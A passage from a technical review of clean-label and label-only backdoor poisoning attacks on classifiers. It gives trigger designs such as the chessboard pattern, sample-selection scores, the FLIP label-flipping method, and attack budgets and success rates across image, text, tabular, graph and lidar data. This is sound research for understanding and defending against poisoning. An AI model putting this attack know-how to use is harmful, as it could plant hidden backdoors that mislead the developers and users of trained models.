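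This result is puzzling because Turner and colleagues made deer harder to recognise, whereas the new trigger makes them easier to recognise, which should shrink the error that drives learning. In the two-feature model, a plausible explanation is that the trigger weight no longer starts at zero. The network already learns part of the pattern from clean deer images, so it has less to learn from the poisoned ones.

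How hard the pictures are to classify still matters, though. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) added the trigger of Zeng and colleagues to 25 CIFAR-10 pictures and varied only which pictures were used. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with easy pictures, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones. So choosing hard pictures and choosing a trigger that suits the class help in separate ways, and an attacker can do both.

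Nguyen and colleagues find hard pictures without training anything. They run the target-class pictures through a publicly available pretrained network and give each picture $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_j),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are its nearest neighbours within the class and $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of their features. With $k = 50$, the highest scores go to pictures that look unlike the rest of the class, and the attacker adds the trigger to those. It is the idea of Turner and colleagues with the alteration left out: the attacker picks odd deer instead of making ordinary deer odd. The score is only a rough guide, with a correlation of about 0.5 with a standard measure of difficulty that requires training on the full dataset. It was enough to make even the plain patch an effective clean-label trigger on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of traffic signs,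 which differ more from the pictures the pretrained network had learned from, selection helped less and the plain patch mostly kept failing.

### A trigger from a formula

The attack that Yang and colleagues published in May 2026 does away with the surrogate and the search. They ask which faint pattern would be easiest to tell apart from the normal variation in photographs. Adding $\alpha\delta$ to every picture moves the average picture by $\alpha\delta$ and leaves the covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how pixels vary together, unchanged. Along any direction $w$, one can compare the squared shift with the combined variance of the clean and triggered pictures. The best direction gives

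$$\max_{w}\; \frac{(\alpha\, w^\top \delta)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta.$$

The pattern should therefore lie along directions in which natural photographs hardly vary. Finding those directions exactly would take data, so Yang and colleagues substitute a general assumption, that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. They also use the same pattern in all three colour channels, so that it changes only brightness. If $g_i$ is the value of the pattern at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $1$, the problem becomes

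$$\max_{g}\; \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum runs over horizontal and vertical neighbours and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No term in the first sum can exceed 4 and no term in the second can exceed 1. A chessboard of alternating $+1$ and $-1$, with $g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$ in row $u$ and column $v$, reaches both limits everywhere. Only the same board with its colours swapped does as well, whatever the constants.

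The attacker adds a faint pattern to randomly chosen pictures of the target class, with a strength of 10 out of 255 pixel levels in most of the experiments, and leaves their labels unchanged. The attack redirects pictures of every other class to the target class, and it works on both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch.

The proof shows that the chessboard maximises a measure of separability, which doesn't guarantee that it makes the best backdoor. Yang and colleagues also tested this by estimating $\Sigma$ from the CIFAR-10 pictures themselves and optimising the pattern numerically, with the colour channels free to differ. That freedom can only help by the separability measure, yet the attack succeeded about 10% of the time, against 93% when they forced the channels to agree and 96% for the chessboard. Much of the attack's success therefore depends on restricting the pattern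 to brightness. They explain that most networks can use contrast in brightness as a cue, but this explanation isn't part of the derivation.

Clean models rarely assigned pictures with the chessboard to the target class, so this trigger, unlike the one by Zeng and colleagues, isn't typical of the class to begin with. Its advantage is probably that a network can detect it easily. Earlier attackers also used unoptimised fixed patterns, such as a sinusoidal wave across the picture, but these did poorly when few pictures were poisoned.

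| Attack | What it redirects | Training from scratch | Trigger in the training data | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent, Turner and colleagues | Every class | Works | Visible patch, or a fainter one | A model trained on similar data |
| Poison Frogs, Shafahi and colleagues | One test picture | Not shown | No trigger | The victim's pretrained model |
| Hidden trigger, Saha and colleagues | One source class | Fails | Absent | The victim's pretrained model and source-class pictures |
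| Witches' Brew, Geiping and colleagues | One test picture | Works | No trigger | The architecture and a trained model |
| Sleeper Agent, Souri and colleagues | One source class | Works | Absent | A surrogate trained on all classes |
| Narcissus, Zeng and colleagues | Every class | Works | Faint noise | Target-class pictures and public pictures of other things |
| Checkerboard, Yang and colleagues | Every class | Works | Faint chessboard | Target-class pictures to carry the trigger |

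Computing time has fallen just as steeply. Yang and colleagues timed six attacks that rely on surrogates or optimisation, including those of Turner, Souri, Zeng and their colleagues, and most took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds to prepare the poison. The chessboard took less than a tenth of a second. Every attacker in the table still has to get altered pictures of the desired class into the training set. The two least demanding attacks also don't let the attacker choose the trigger. Souri and colleagues can use any patch they like, while an attacker with the chessboard has to overlay a precise pattern on the whole test picture, and a strong blur can remove it.

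### Real objects and lidar

That loss of choice matters when the trigger must be an ordinary object in front of a camera. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, describes an attack in which an employee wears a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face recognition system identifies them as the chief executive. The glasses look different in every photograph, depending on angle and light, so memorising one fixed pattern is not enough. The attackers return to imitating a dirty-label attack. They collect photographs of the employee wearing the glasses, work out what a model would learn if those photographs were labelled as the executive, and perturb correctly labelled photographs of the executive so that a model learns the same thing from them.

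They compare the two kinds of training at three levels: features, gradients and the parameters themselves. For parameters, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta_{t+1}(\delta)\|_2^2}{\|\theta^*_{t+m} - \theta^*_{t}\|_2^2}.$$

Both models start from the same parameters, $\theta^*_t$. One takes $m$ training steps on the mislabelled photographs to reach $\theta^*_{t+m}$, and the other takes a single step on the correctly labelled poison to reach $\theta_{t+1}(\delta)$. If the two results matched exactly, one step on the poison would replace $m$ steps of dirty-label training. This approach again assumes that the attacker has access to the training data, knows the architecture, and targets one source class on a pretrained network.

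*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shows that the attack's success depends heavily on the trigger object. Sunglasses worked far better on faces than a tennis ball did on pictures of cats, perhaps because the glasses hide the eyes and nose while the ball leaves the cat visible. For one pair of volunteers, the model mistook about a quarter of the sunglasses pictures for the target person before the attackers had added any trigger pictures to the training set, possibly because that person wore similar glasses in the clean photographs. The backdoors also activated when they shouldn't have, in response to other objects or other people.

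*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) applies the designed trigger to lidar, a sensor that scans its surroundings with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. A self-driving car's detector draws a box around each object in the cloud and labels its class. Parsons and Li optimise a small cluster of 250 points so that a surrogate detector reports a car with high confidence. They add the cluster to some of the cars in the training scans without changing the class labels or boxes. The trained detector then often reports a pedestrian or cyclist as a car when the cluster is added to them.

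The surrogate learns general shapes from one public driving dataset and cars from another, much as Zeng and colleagues' surrogate learns from public pictures. It had to work on raw points, because many other detectors first sort the points into cells, a step gradients can't pass through. The trigger still transferred to detectors that use cells. Parsons and Li have only inserted the points into recorded scans by computer, and they leave open whether a real object on a pedestrian would have the same effect.

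## How many more poisoned examples are needed without label control?

With the same plain trigger, attackers who have to keep every label correct have needed from about three times to more than a hundred times as many poisoned examples as attackers who can use wrong labels. On some data, though, keeping the labels correct seems to have made almost no difference. Attackers who design the trigger for the task can now succeed with as few correctly labelled pictures as earlier attackers needed mislabelled ones. But the earlier attackers used a plain trigger, so this comparison doesn't show how much wrong labels would help an attacker with a designed one.

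### Why budgets are hard to compare

The same attack on the same dataset can give very different results. Zeng and colleagues tested BadNets, the dirty-label patch attack of Gu and colleagues, on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They labelled 50 patched pictures "bullfrog", trained a ResNet-18 and measured a success rate of 0.39%. *Hide in Plain Sight* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of 78.47% with the same number of patched pictures, the same label and the same architecture.

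Chen and colleagues trained on 50,000 pictures and Zeng and colleagues on 100,000, so 50 poisoned pictures made up 0.1% of Chen's training set and 0.05% of Zeng's. The attacker's aim probably matters more. One attack had to make the network classify pictures from all 199 other classes as bullfrogs, while the other had to do this only for tailed frogs, which already look a good deal like bullfrogs. The network architecture matters too. When Chen and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with MobileNetV2, the success rate fell to 1.26%.

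The hidden-trigger attack relies on a pretrained network, and it succeeded only 4.87% of the time when Zeng and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The chessboard trigger of Yang and colleagues depends less on pretraining. On IN-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, it succeeded 84% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and between 79% and 85% of the time on three larger pretrained networks. Success rates also vary with data augmentation, which can disable a corner patch.

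The strength of the trigger at test time is easy to overlook. Zeng and colleagues triple it, on the grounds that people check test inputs less closely than training data. The two-feature model of deer and trucks suggests that this helps an attacker without label control far more than one with it. If the test-time trigger is $\gamma$ times as strong, the trigger weight only has to reach $w_c/\gamma$. The amounts of training needed with the correct and the wrong label are then

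$$\frac{w_c}{\gamma} + e^{w_c}\left(e^{w_c/\gamma} - 1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{w_c}{\gamma} + e^{-w_c}\left(e^{w_c/\gamma} - 1\right).$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the correct label takes about 132 units of training instead of 2,356, and the wrong label takes 1.4 instead of 4.9, so the ratio between them drops from about 480 to just under 100. Real networks also respond strongly to amplification. When Yang and colleagues added a faint chessboard, 4 levels strong, to 20 CIFAR-10 training pictures, the attack succeeded 37% of the time with the same strength at test time and 96% of the time with 10 levels. Some of the apparent improvement in clean-label attacks may therefore come from using a stronger trigger at test time.

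Together, these choices can make the same attack look excellent in one paper and useless in the next. Zeng and colleagues report 97% success for their own attack with 25 CIFAR-10 pictures. Nguyen and colleagues got 56% with that trigger on 25 random pictures. Yang and colleagues got 0.53% with 20 pictures, after limiting the noise to 10 levels and keeping it at that strength for the test. They got only 50.1% even with 500 pictures and the attack's published settings, so having fewer pictures can't explain that lower success rate. Success rates also vary widely for Sleeper Agent, the gradient-matching backdoor. With 20 or 25 pictures, it succeeded 42% of the time in tests by Chen and colleagues, 6% in those by Zeng and colleagues and 0.7% in those by Yang and colleagues.

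*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) found that poisoning attacks were highly sensitive to the test set-up and proposed standard benchmarks. Results still depend heavily on the budget. When Yang and colleagues reran nine earlier clean-label attacks with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, five of the nine succeeded less than 1% of the time. With 500 pictures and each attack's published settings, five of the nine succeeded more than 90% of the time. Researchers introducing a new attack naturally test at budgets where it works, which makes older attacks designed for larger budgets look weak.

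### The ceiling on clean-label poison

An attacker who alters a picture without touching its label can only use pictures that already belong to the target class. If the training set has $N$ examples, $N_t$ of them in the target class, and the attacker poisons $m$, then

$$\frac{m}{N} \le \frac{N_t}{N} = \frac{1}{K},$$

where the last step holds for $K$ classes of equal size. A dirty-label attacker can take pictures from all the other classes, so the corresponding limit is $(K-1)/K$. On CIFAR-10 the two limits are 10% and 90%.

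At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, an attacker alters 50 of Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training pictures. Each class has only 500 pictures, so altering 50 bullfrog pictures changes a tenth of that class. The table gives the same conversion for the budgets that Yang and colleagues used and for Zeng and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet budget.

| Dataset | Training pictures | In the target class | Ceiling | Poisoned | Share of all data | Share of the class |
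|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.05% | 10% |
| IN-100 | 129,395 | 1,300 | 1% | 520 | 0.4% | 40% |
| CelebA-8 | 162,770 | 46,088 | 28% | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% |

CelebA-8 sorts face photographs into eight unequal classes by combining three attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. One contributor could easily supply 20 of its 46,088 faces, but an attacker on IN-100 would have to supply 520 of the 1,300 pictures of one kind of object, or 40% of that class.

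The limit on poisoned examples can make an attack with a weak trigger impossible. Zeng and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, attacks using plain triggers and correct labels had to poison about 70% of the target class (3,500 images, or 7% of the dataset) to exceed a 90% success rate. With 100 equal classes, each class would hold only 1% of the data, so an attack that needed 7% would be impossible, although the share needed may well change with the number of classes.

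Poisoning most of a class also lowers the model's accuracy on that class. With 70% of the target class poisoned, accuracy on clean pictures of it fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. A developer who compared accuracy across classes would see that something was wrong. The dirty-label patch attack, which used 25 pictures, left accuracy on the target class at 93.6%.

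The $1/K$ ceiling applies to an attacker who alters pictures already in the dataset. If the attacker instead adds $m$ new pictures to $N$ clean ones, the poisoned share is $m/(N+m)$, which can exceed $1/K$. This enlarges the target class, so the attacker can add only as many deer pictures as the developer will accept without investigating.

### The same trigger with correct and wrong labels

To measure the value of label control, an experiment must change only the poisoned examples' labels and keep the data, model and trigger fixed. Zeng and colleagues did this with "bird" as the target class and two older triggers, the BadNets patch and a faint pattern blended over the whole picture. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, both triggers had attack success rates more than 76 percentage points lower with correct labels than with labels chosen by the attacker.

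Xing and colleagues ran the same comparison on networks of linked records, including the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer. The figures below are averages over all target classes for GraphSAGE, one of their three models.

| Data | Trigger | Poisoned examples | Success, correct labels | Success, wrong labels | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 25 of 50,000 | 2.6% | 88.1% | Zeng and colleagues |
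| CIFAR-10 | Blended pattern | 25 of 50,000 | 1.4% | 78.0% | Zeng and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 400 of 50,000 | 12.7% | 90.1% | Zeng and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, cats to birds | Patch | 25 of 25,000 | 2.2% | 55.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| PubFig, celebrity faces | Blended pattern | 3 of 12,454 | 1.6% | 30.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 50 of 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | Zeng and colleagues |
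| Tiny-ImageNet, tailed frogs to bullfrogs | Patch | 50 of 50,000 | 0.3% | 78.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Cora | Copied features | 4% | 80% | 96% | Xing and colleagues |
| CiteSeer | Copied features | 4% | 98% | 99% | Xing and colleagues |

A gap in percentage points depends heavily on the budget. Both versions of the attack score close to zero if the budget is too small for either, as with the patch on the full Tiny-ImageNet, and close to 100% if it is large enough for both. A small gap in either case is not good evidence that the labels don't matter.

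Another likely cause of the small gaps on citation networks is the trigger. Xing and colleagues copy it from the largest feature values of a well-connected record in the target class, so it already suggests that class before any poisoning. Although the average gap on Cora is small, for one target class correct labels gave 47.6% success and wrong labels 98.5%. On Flickr, a much larger network of images, GraphSAGE showed almost no gap, possibly because of the poisoning budget. If the 4% budget is a share of the training set, it is 1,785 records, more than the smallest class contains.

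Comparing how many examples each version needs for the same success rate avoids part of this problem but takes many more training runs. In Turner and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, even 17 times as many correctly labelled pictures as mislabelled ones were too few for most target classes. In Zeng and colleagues' results on the same dataset, 25 mislabelled pictures gave 88% success, while it took around 3,500 correctly labelled ones, about 140 times as many, to reach a little over 90%.

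The ratio is much smaller for tables of numbers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) attacked models that predict things like the type of forest on a plot of land. Their trigger sets one column to a value 10% beyond its normal range. On the forest data, the attack on a network called TabNet needed 37 mislabelled rows or 121 correctly labelled ones, about 3.3 times as many. A value that no clean row contains is probably very easy for a network to learn, which would help the attacker most when the poisoned rows are correctly labelled, because the network can largely fit those rows without the trigger. However, the clean-label attack mostly failed against SAINT, another network for tables, on datasets with more than two classes.

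The poisoning rates in this experiment look far more dramatic than the row counts. Pleiter and colleagues give the dirty-label rate as 0.01% and the clean-label rate as nearly 2%, apparently a factor of 200. But the first is a share of about 370,000 training rows and the second a share of the 6,075 rows in the target class. If $r_d$ is the dirty-label rate in the whole dataset and $r_c$ the clean-label rate within the target class, the ratio of poisoned rows is

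$$\frac{r_c N_t}{r_d N}.$$

Pleiter and colleagues report that the clean-label attack needed twice the poisoning rate on two other datasets, HIGGS and LOAN, which each have two classes. If the clean-label rate is again a share of the target class, and that class holds about half the rows, the ratio of poisoned rows between the two attacks is about $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. The doubled rate would then come entirely from dividing by the size of the target class instead of the whole dataset.

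### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker who can't choose labels can recover some of the attack's lost strength by poisoning examples that are hard to classify, in text as well as in images. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* tests this on film reviews and hate-speech detection, with triggers such as a fixed sentence, a few nonsense words or a Biblical writing style. The attacker first trains a surrogate model, then adds the trigger to the texts that the surrogate rates least likely to belong to the target class. Some of those texts may already be mislabelled, which gives the attacker the benefit of a wrong label without having to assign one.

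With 2% of the training set poisoned, average success over 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger rose from 42.2% with random selection to 67.7%. This increase overstates the effect. In one of the random runs, the model classified 49.9% of clean reviews correctly when choosing between two labels, so it had learned nothing, and its success rate of zero is not evidence about random selection. Several other runs with zero success have a clean accuracy of exactly 86.0%, as expected if the models always give the same answer.

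The gain from selection varied by model. On DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that learned the task in every run, selection raised average success from 49% to 76%. On an LSTM, an older kind of network trained from scratch, it raised success only from 58% to 61%. The surrogate was BERT, a close relative of DistilBERT, and different texts may be difficult for an LSTM. So a clean-label attacker can gain a lot from careful selection but has to guess fairly well what kind of model the developer will train.

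### Designed triggers against plain ones

The most striking clean-label results come from attackers who also design the trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.81% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures, while the best earlier clean-label attack that redirects every class succeeded 1.72% of the time. Both attacks kept the labels correct, so this compares triggers rather than labels. The two dirty-label attacks in the same test reached 0.39% and 0.47%, so wrong labels didn't make a plain trigger work at that budget either.

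On other datasets, a designed trigger with correct labels beat plain triggers with wrong ones. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, Zeng and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 97.36%, compared with 88.12% for the mislabelled patch. On PubFig, their attack reached 99.89% with three correctly labelled photographs of one celebrity, while the mislabelled patch failed completely.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern while developing a way for people to check whether a company has trained a model on their photographs without permission. The owner adds a faint trigger to some photographs before publishing them, then tests whether the company's model responds to it. The method has to be clean-label because the owner doesn't control the company's labels and doesn't want the photographs to look tampered with.

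They compared their optimised trigger with dirty-label BadNets on three networks and three datasets, poisoning 0.1% of the data each time. The clean-label trigger won all nine comparisons, but by very different margins:

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean / dirty | CIFAR-100, clean / dirty | Tiny-ImageNet, clean / dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.8% / 55.5% | 69.7% / 2.1% | 82.7% / 78.5% |
| VGG16 | 82.3% / 7.3% | 75.3% / 3.1% | 57.4% / 48.3% |
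| MobileNetV2 | 55.4% / 4.6% | 64.2% / 1.0% | 62.4% / 1.3% |

In the three comparisons where the dirty-label attack worked reasonably well, the clean-label trigger was ahead by 4 to 9 points. Its larger leads all came where the dirty-label attack barely worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that at such a low poisoning rate the network sees too few patched pictures to learn to link the patch to the target class. Their own trigger also had the advantage of being computed, on a model of their own, to push source-class pictures towards the target class, and they amplified it at test time.

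Owners checking whether a company used their photographs also need a lower success rate than an attacker would. With 30 queries, a rate above 23.35% on CIFAR-10 is enough for the owner to conclude that the company did. A rate of 55% is therefore more than enough for an audit, but it might be too low for an attacker who wants to get past a face-recognition gate.

Yang and colleagues have since attacked CIFAR-10 by adding a chessboard pattern to just one correctly labelled picture out of 50,000. The attack succeeded 74% of the time, and 96% when they made the pattern 1.5 times as strong at test time. With 20 pictures, it reached 96% without the stronger pattern. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the full-brightness BadNets patch reached 88% with 25 mislabelled pictures. So a clean-label attacker no longer needs more pictures than the classic dirty-label attacker did, at least on this dataset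 and with this kind of network.

### What would a designed trigger gain from wrong labels?

Wrong labels may still be valuable, because an attacker who controls labels can use a designed trigger too. A fair test would compare the same designed trigger on correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures. The same kind of comparison revealed the gap for patches.

Optimising a trigger doesn't by itself make up for losing control of the labels. The smooth noise in the table of controlled comparisons was optimised to avoid the fine, sharp detail that some detectors check for. With 400 poisoned pictures, it succeeded 90% of the time with wrong labels and 13% with correct ones. The purpose of the optimisation matters. Zeng and colleagues applied the same smoothness filter to their own trigger, which they had optimised to look typical of the target class, and it reached 90% with correct labels.

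A trigger like that might gain less from wrong labels than a patch does. If the noise already shifts the network's output for a truck slightly towards "bird", labelling the truck "bird" produces a smaller error for the network to learn from. This effect is modest in the two-feature model. If a designed trigger starts with half the weight it needs, a mislabelled truck pulls on the trigger weight with a strength of 0.875, compared with 0.98 for a plain trigger. The pull of a correctly labelled example falls by a much larger proportion, from 0.02 to 0.003. Wrong labels would therefore still be a large advantage, but the model is too crude to estimate its size reliably, since it would hardly have predicted that one correctly labelled picture could plant a backdoor.

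An attacker could gain less from wrong labels when the clean-label attack already succeeds often with few poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, wrong labels could at best cut the number of poisoned pictures from 20 to one, or raise the success rate from 96% to 100%. Few attackers would risk visible mislabelling for such a small gain.

Extra poisoned examples can help more on other networks. With 20 chessboard pictures, Yang and colleagues reached an attack success rate of only 36% on a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 100 pictures, the rate rose to 54%. They suspect that such networks need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, both for the ordinary task and for the backdoor.

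Label control has the most room to reduce the number of poisoned pictures on IN-100, where the chessboard trigger needed 520 for 84% success and reached only 59% with 460. A clean-label attacker there has to poison about two-fifths of a class for a good result and has at most 1,300 pictures to use. An attacker who could choose labels could also use about 128,000 pictures from the other classes. Earlier attacks have already used chessboards as ready-made triggers with wrong labels, so it would be easy to run the missing comparison of the same trigger with and without label control.

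## Can an attacker who changes only labels plant a backdoor?

An attacker who controls only labels can plant a backdoor, even though no picture in the training set contains the trigger. This is harder to understand than ordinary label flipping, in which the model learns wrong answers. Relabelling enough trucks as "deer" makes the model worse at recognising trucks, and a few well-chosen flips can change its answer on one particular picture. A backdoored model, however, has to keep recognising ordinary trucks and call a truck a deer only when the picture contains a pattern that never appeared in training.

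In the two-feature model of deer and trucks, an attacker who changes only labels cannot plant a backdoor, because each example pulls the trigger weight in proportion to $(y-p)\,t$, and $t = 0$ for every clean picture. Real pictures, however, can partly match the trigger. If the trigger is a set of faint stripes, some trucks will have slightly stripy textures anyway. A truck with $t = 0.05$ that is labelled "deer" pulls the trigger weight with a strength of $0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.049$, a twentieth of the pull of a truck with the full trigger, so the attacker would need about 20 times as many wrong labels. Each wrong label would also pull the content weight down with the full strength of 0.98, making the model worse at recognising ordinary trucks. Experiments on real networks show both drawbacks.

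### FLIP in three steps

FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), by Jha and colleagues, starts from a dirty-label attack that the attacker can't carry out, then searches for labels on clean pictures that would have the same effect on training.

The attacker first trains an "expert" model on a private, conventionally backdoored copy of the data. For CIFAR-10, this copy contains an extra version of each of the 5,000 truck images, with the trigger added and the label "deer". The developer never receives the expert. The attacker only needs its parameters, saved at regular intervals during training, to track how a model changes as it acquires the backdoor.

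In the second step, the attacker gives every clean picture a soft label, a list of probabilities for the ten classes, and adjusts these probabilities. Starting from the recorded parameters $\theta_k$, the attacker takes two separate training steps. One uses the expert's own batch of pictures, triggered trucks included, and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the clean versions of the same pictures with the soft labels, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The quantity to minimise is

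$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{param}} = \frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}.$$

If this were zero at every step, training on the clean pictures would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. Both steps start from the same parameters and have the same step size, so the ratio equals

$$\frac{\|g_{\text{poison}} - g_{\text{label}}\|^2}{\|g_{\text{poison}}\|^2},$$

where $g_{\text{poison}}$ and $g_{\text{label}}$ are the gradients of the two batches. FLIP is therefore a relative of the gradient-matching attacks of Geiping, Souri and their colleagues, except that the attacker adjusts labels instead of pixels.

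The last step turns the soft labels into ordinary ones, since an annotator usually has to name a single class. If $\ell_{i,c}$ is the score behind the soft label's probability for class $c$, the attacker ranks the pictures by

$$s(x_i) = \max_{c \neq y_i} \ell_{i,c} - \ell_{i,y_i}$$

and flips the $m$ labels with the highest values, each to its highest-scoring wrong class. Nothing in the formula requires the flips to fall on trucks or the new labels to be "deer". Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, counted where they fall. Of 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 had the new label "deer". That is about a quarter of all the trucks in CIFAR-10.

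### How clean pictures can imitate a trigger

The last layer of the network shows why such labels can exist. If $f(x_i)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for picture $i$, $p_i$ the model's list of probabilities and $\tilde{y}_i$ the soft label, the gradient for the last layer's weights is

$$\sum_i (p_i - \tilde{y}_i)\, f(x_i)^\top.$$

The attacker can't change a picture's features but can choose its label, which determines how strongly and in which direction those features affect the last layer. If a weighted mixture of clean pictures' features resembles the features of a triggered truck, the last layer changes as if that truck were in the batch. With soft labels, the attacker can adjust 2,304 numbers in a batch of 256 pictures, while the last layer of the ResNet-32 that Jha and colleagues used most has 640 weights. But the whole network has about half a million parameters,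 and each label has to work at many points in training, so the match is only approximate.

The two-feature model suggests a simpler attack, which is to flip the labels of the trucks whose pixels most resemble the trigger. Jha and colleagues tried this with the striped trigger and 1,000 flips. It succeeded 17.9% of the time, barely more than the 16.2% they got by relabelling random trucks. FLIP reached 99.4%, so the resemblance that matters is in the network's learned features rather than in the pixels.

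Those features take some training to develop. When the attacker matched the gradients of an untrained network, flipping 1,000 labels gave a success rate of only 12.1%. With an expert trained for one pass through the data, the rate was 85%, and with five passes it was 98%.

### How well FLIP works

Jha and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32: faint stripes across the picture, a small black-and-white patch in each corner, and three pixels in fixed colours. The table gives attack success rates by the number of flipped labels.

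| Trigger | Pictures redirected | 150 flips | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Trucks | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Four patches | Trucks | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Three pixels | Trucks | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| Stripes | Every class but deer | 17.2% | 28.0% | 58.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% |

With the striped trigger, flipping 1,000 labels, or 2% of the total, lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The three-pixel trigger mostly fails. Jha and colleagues describe it as the weakest of the three triggers, with the smallest effect on the pixels, and perhaps no mixture of clean pictures imitates it well.

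A model can score a high success rate on striped trucks without having a backdoor if it calls all trucks deer. Relabelling 5,000 random trucks gave 94.9% success, but that is every truck in CIFAR-10's training set. The resulting model presumably calls trucks deer with or without stripes, and its clean accuracy fell to 83%. FLIP's success can't be explained this way, because its clean accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. Trucks make up a tenth of the test set, so even if the whole loss fell on them, it would amount to 18% of trucks, far below FLIP's 99.4% success rate.

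Results on other networks and datasets were more mixed. With 1,000 flips and the striped trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 81% for a ResNet-18 and 48% for a VGG-19, an older and much larger network. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacker wanted tarantulas classified as alligators, the success rate levelled off at about 57%, possibly because the attacker runs out of tarantula images, of which there are only 500.

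In October 2026, Dey and Islam reran the attack with 1,500 flips. The striped trigger succeeded 99.73% of the time over three runs, almost matching the published 99.8%. The patch trigger succeeded only 32.4% of the time, compared with the published 99.9%, but they put the patch in one corner instead of all four and ran the test only once, so they don't treat it as a like-for-like comparison. The missing corners may well explain the gap, since data augmentation disabled the one-corner patch in the attack by Turner and colleagues. The evidence for the patch attack's strength therefore still comes only from the original experiments.

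Dey and Islam also tried the stripes on other pairs of classes. The attack made the model classify 94.7% of striped dogs as cats and 99.4% of striped cars as trucks. A model trained on clean labels classifies about 6% of striped dogs as cats, so a small part of the 94.7% is ordinary misclassification.

### When the attacker knows less

An attacker using FLIP doesn't need to know the developer's exact network, at least among similar ones. When the developer trained a ResNet-18, 1,500 flips designed on a ResNet-32 gave 98% success, compared with 82% for flips designed on a ResNet-18. When the developer trained a VGG-19, 1,000 flips gave a little under 50% success whether they were designed on a ResNet-32 or a VGG-19. In the hardest test, the developer trained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer, and 1,500 flips designed on a ResNet-32 gave 40% success.

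Access to the pictures matters more. With 1,000 flips, the success rate was 97% if the attacker saw 80% of the training set, 63% with 40%, and 16% with 20%. At 20%, the attack did no better than relabelling random trucks, probably because a fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks, which leaves an attacker with 1,000 flips hardly any choice among them.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assesses FLIP less favorably, describing it as highly sensitive to the developer's architecture. It reports that, on average over six datasets, getting above 50% success often lowered clean accuracy by more than 8 points. Its attacker wanted to redirect every class, whereas Jha and colleagues tested mismatched networks only on trucks. The average also includes datasets on which FLIP barely worked.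 FLIP is probably fairly robust for one source class on CIFAR-10 and much less so beyond that.

The attack needs little computing in either case. Jha and colleagues estimate that producing one expert and one set of labels takes just under an hour on a single graphics card. Labels from one expert worked nearly as well as labels from 50.

### Labels from a teacher model

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on clean pictures, using a "teacher" model's probabilities as the labels. An attacker who supplies the teacher controls the labels but not the pictures.

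A teacher model with an ordinary backdoor passes almost none of it on to a student trained on its labels. In Jha and colleagues' test, the teacher responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time and its student 0.2% of the time. The backdoor affects the teacher's labels only for pictures that contain the trigger. The developer gives the teacher clean pictures to label, so the labels carry hardly any trace of the backdoor.

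Labels designed for the purpose do carry it. The variant called softFLIP leaves out the rounding step and mixes each soft label $\tilde{y}_i$ with the correct label $y_i$:

$$\alpha\, y_i + (1-\alpha)\, \tilde{y}_i.$$

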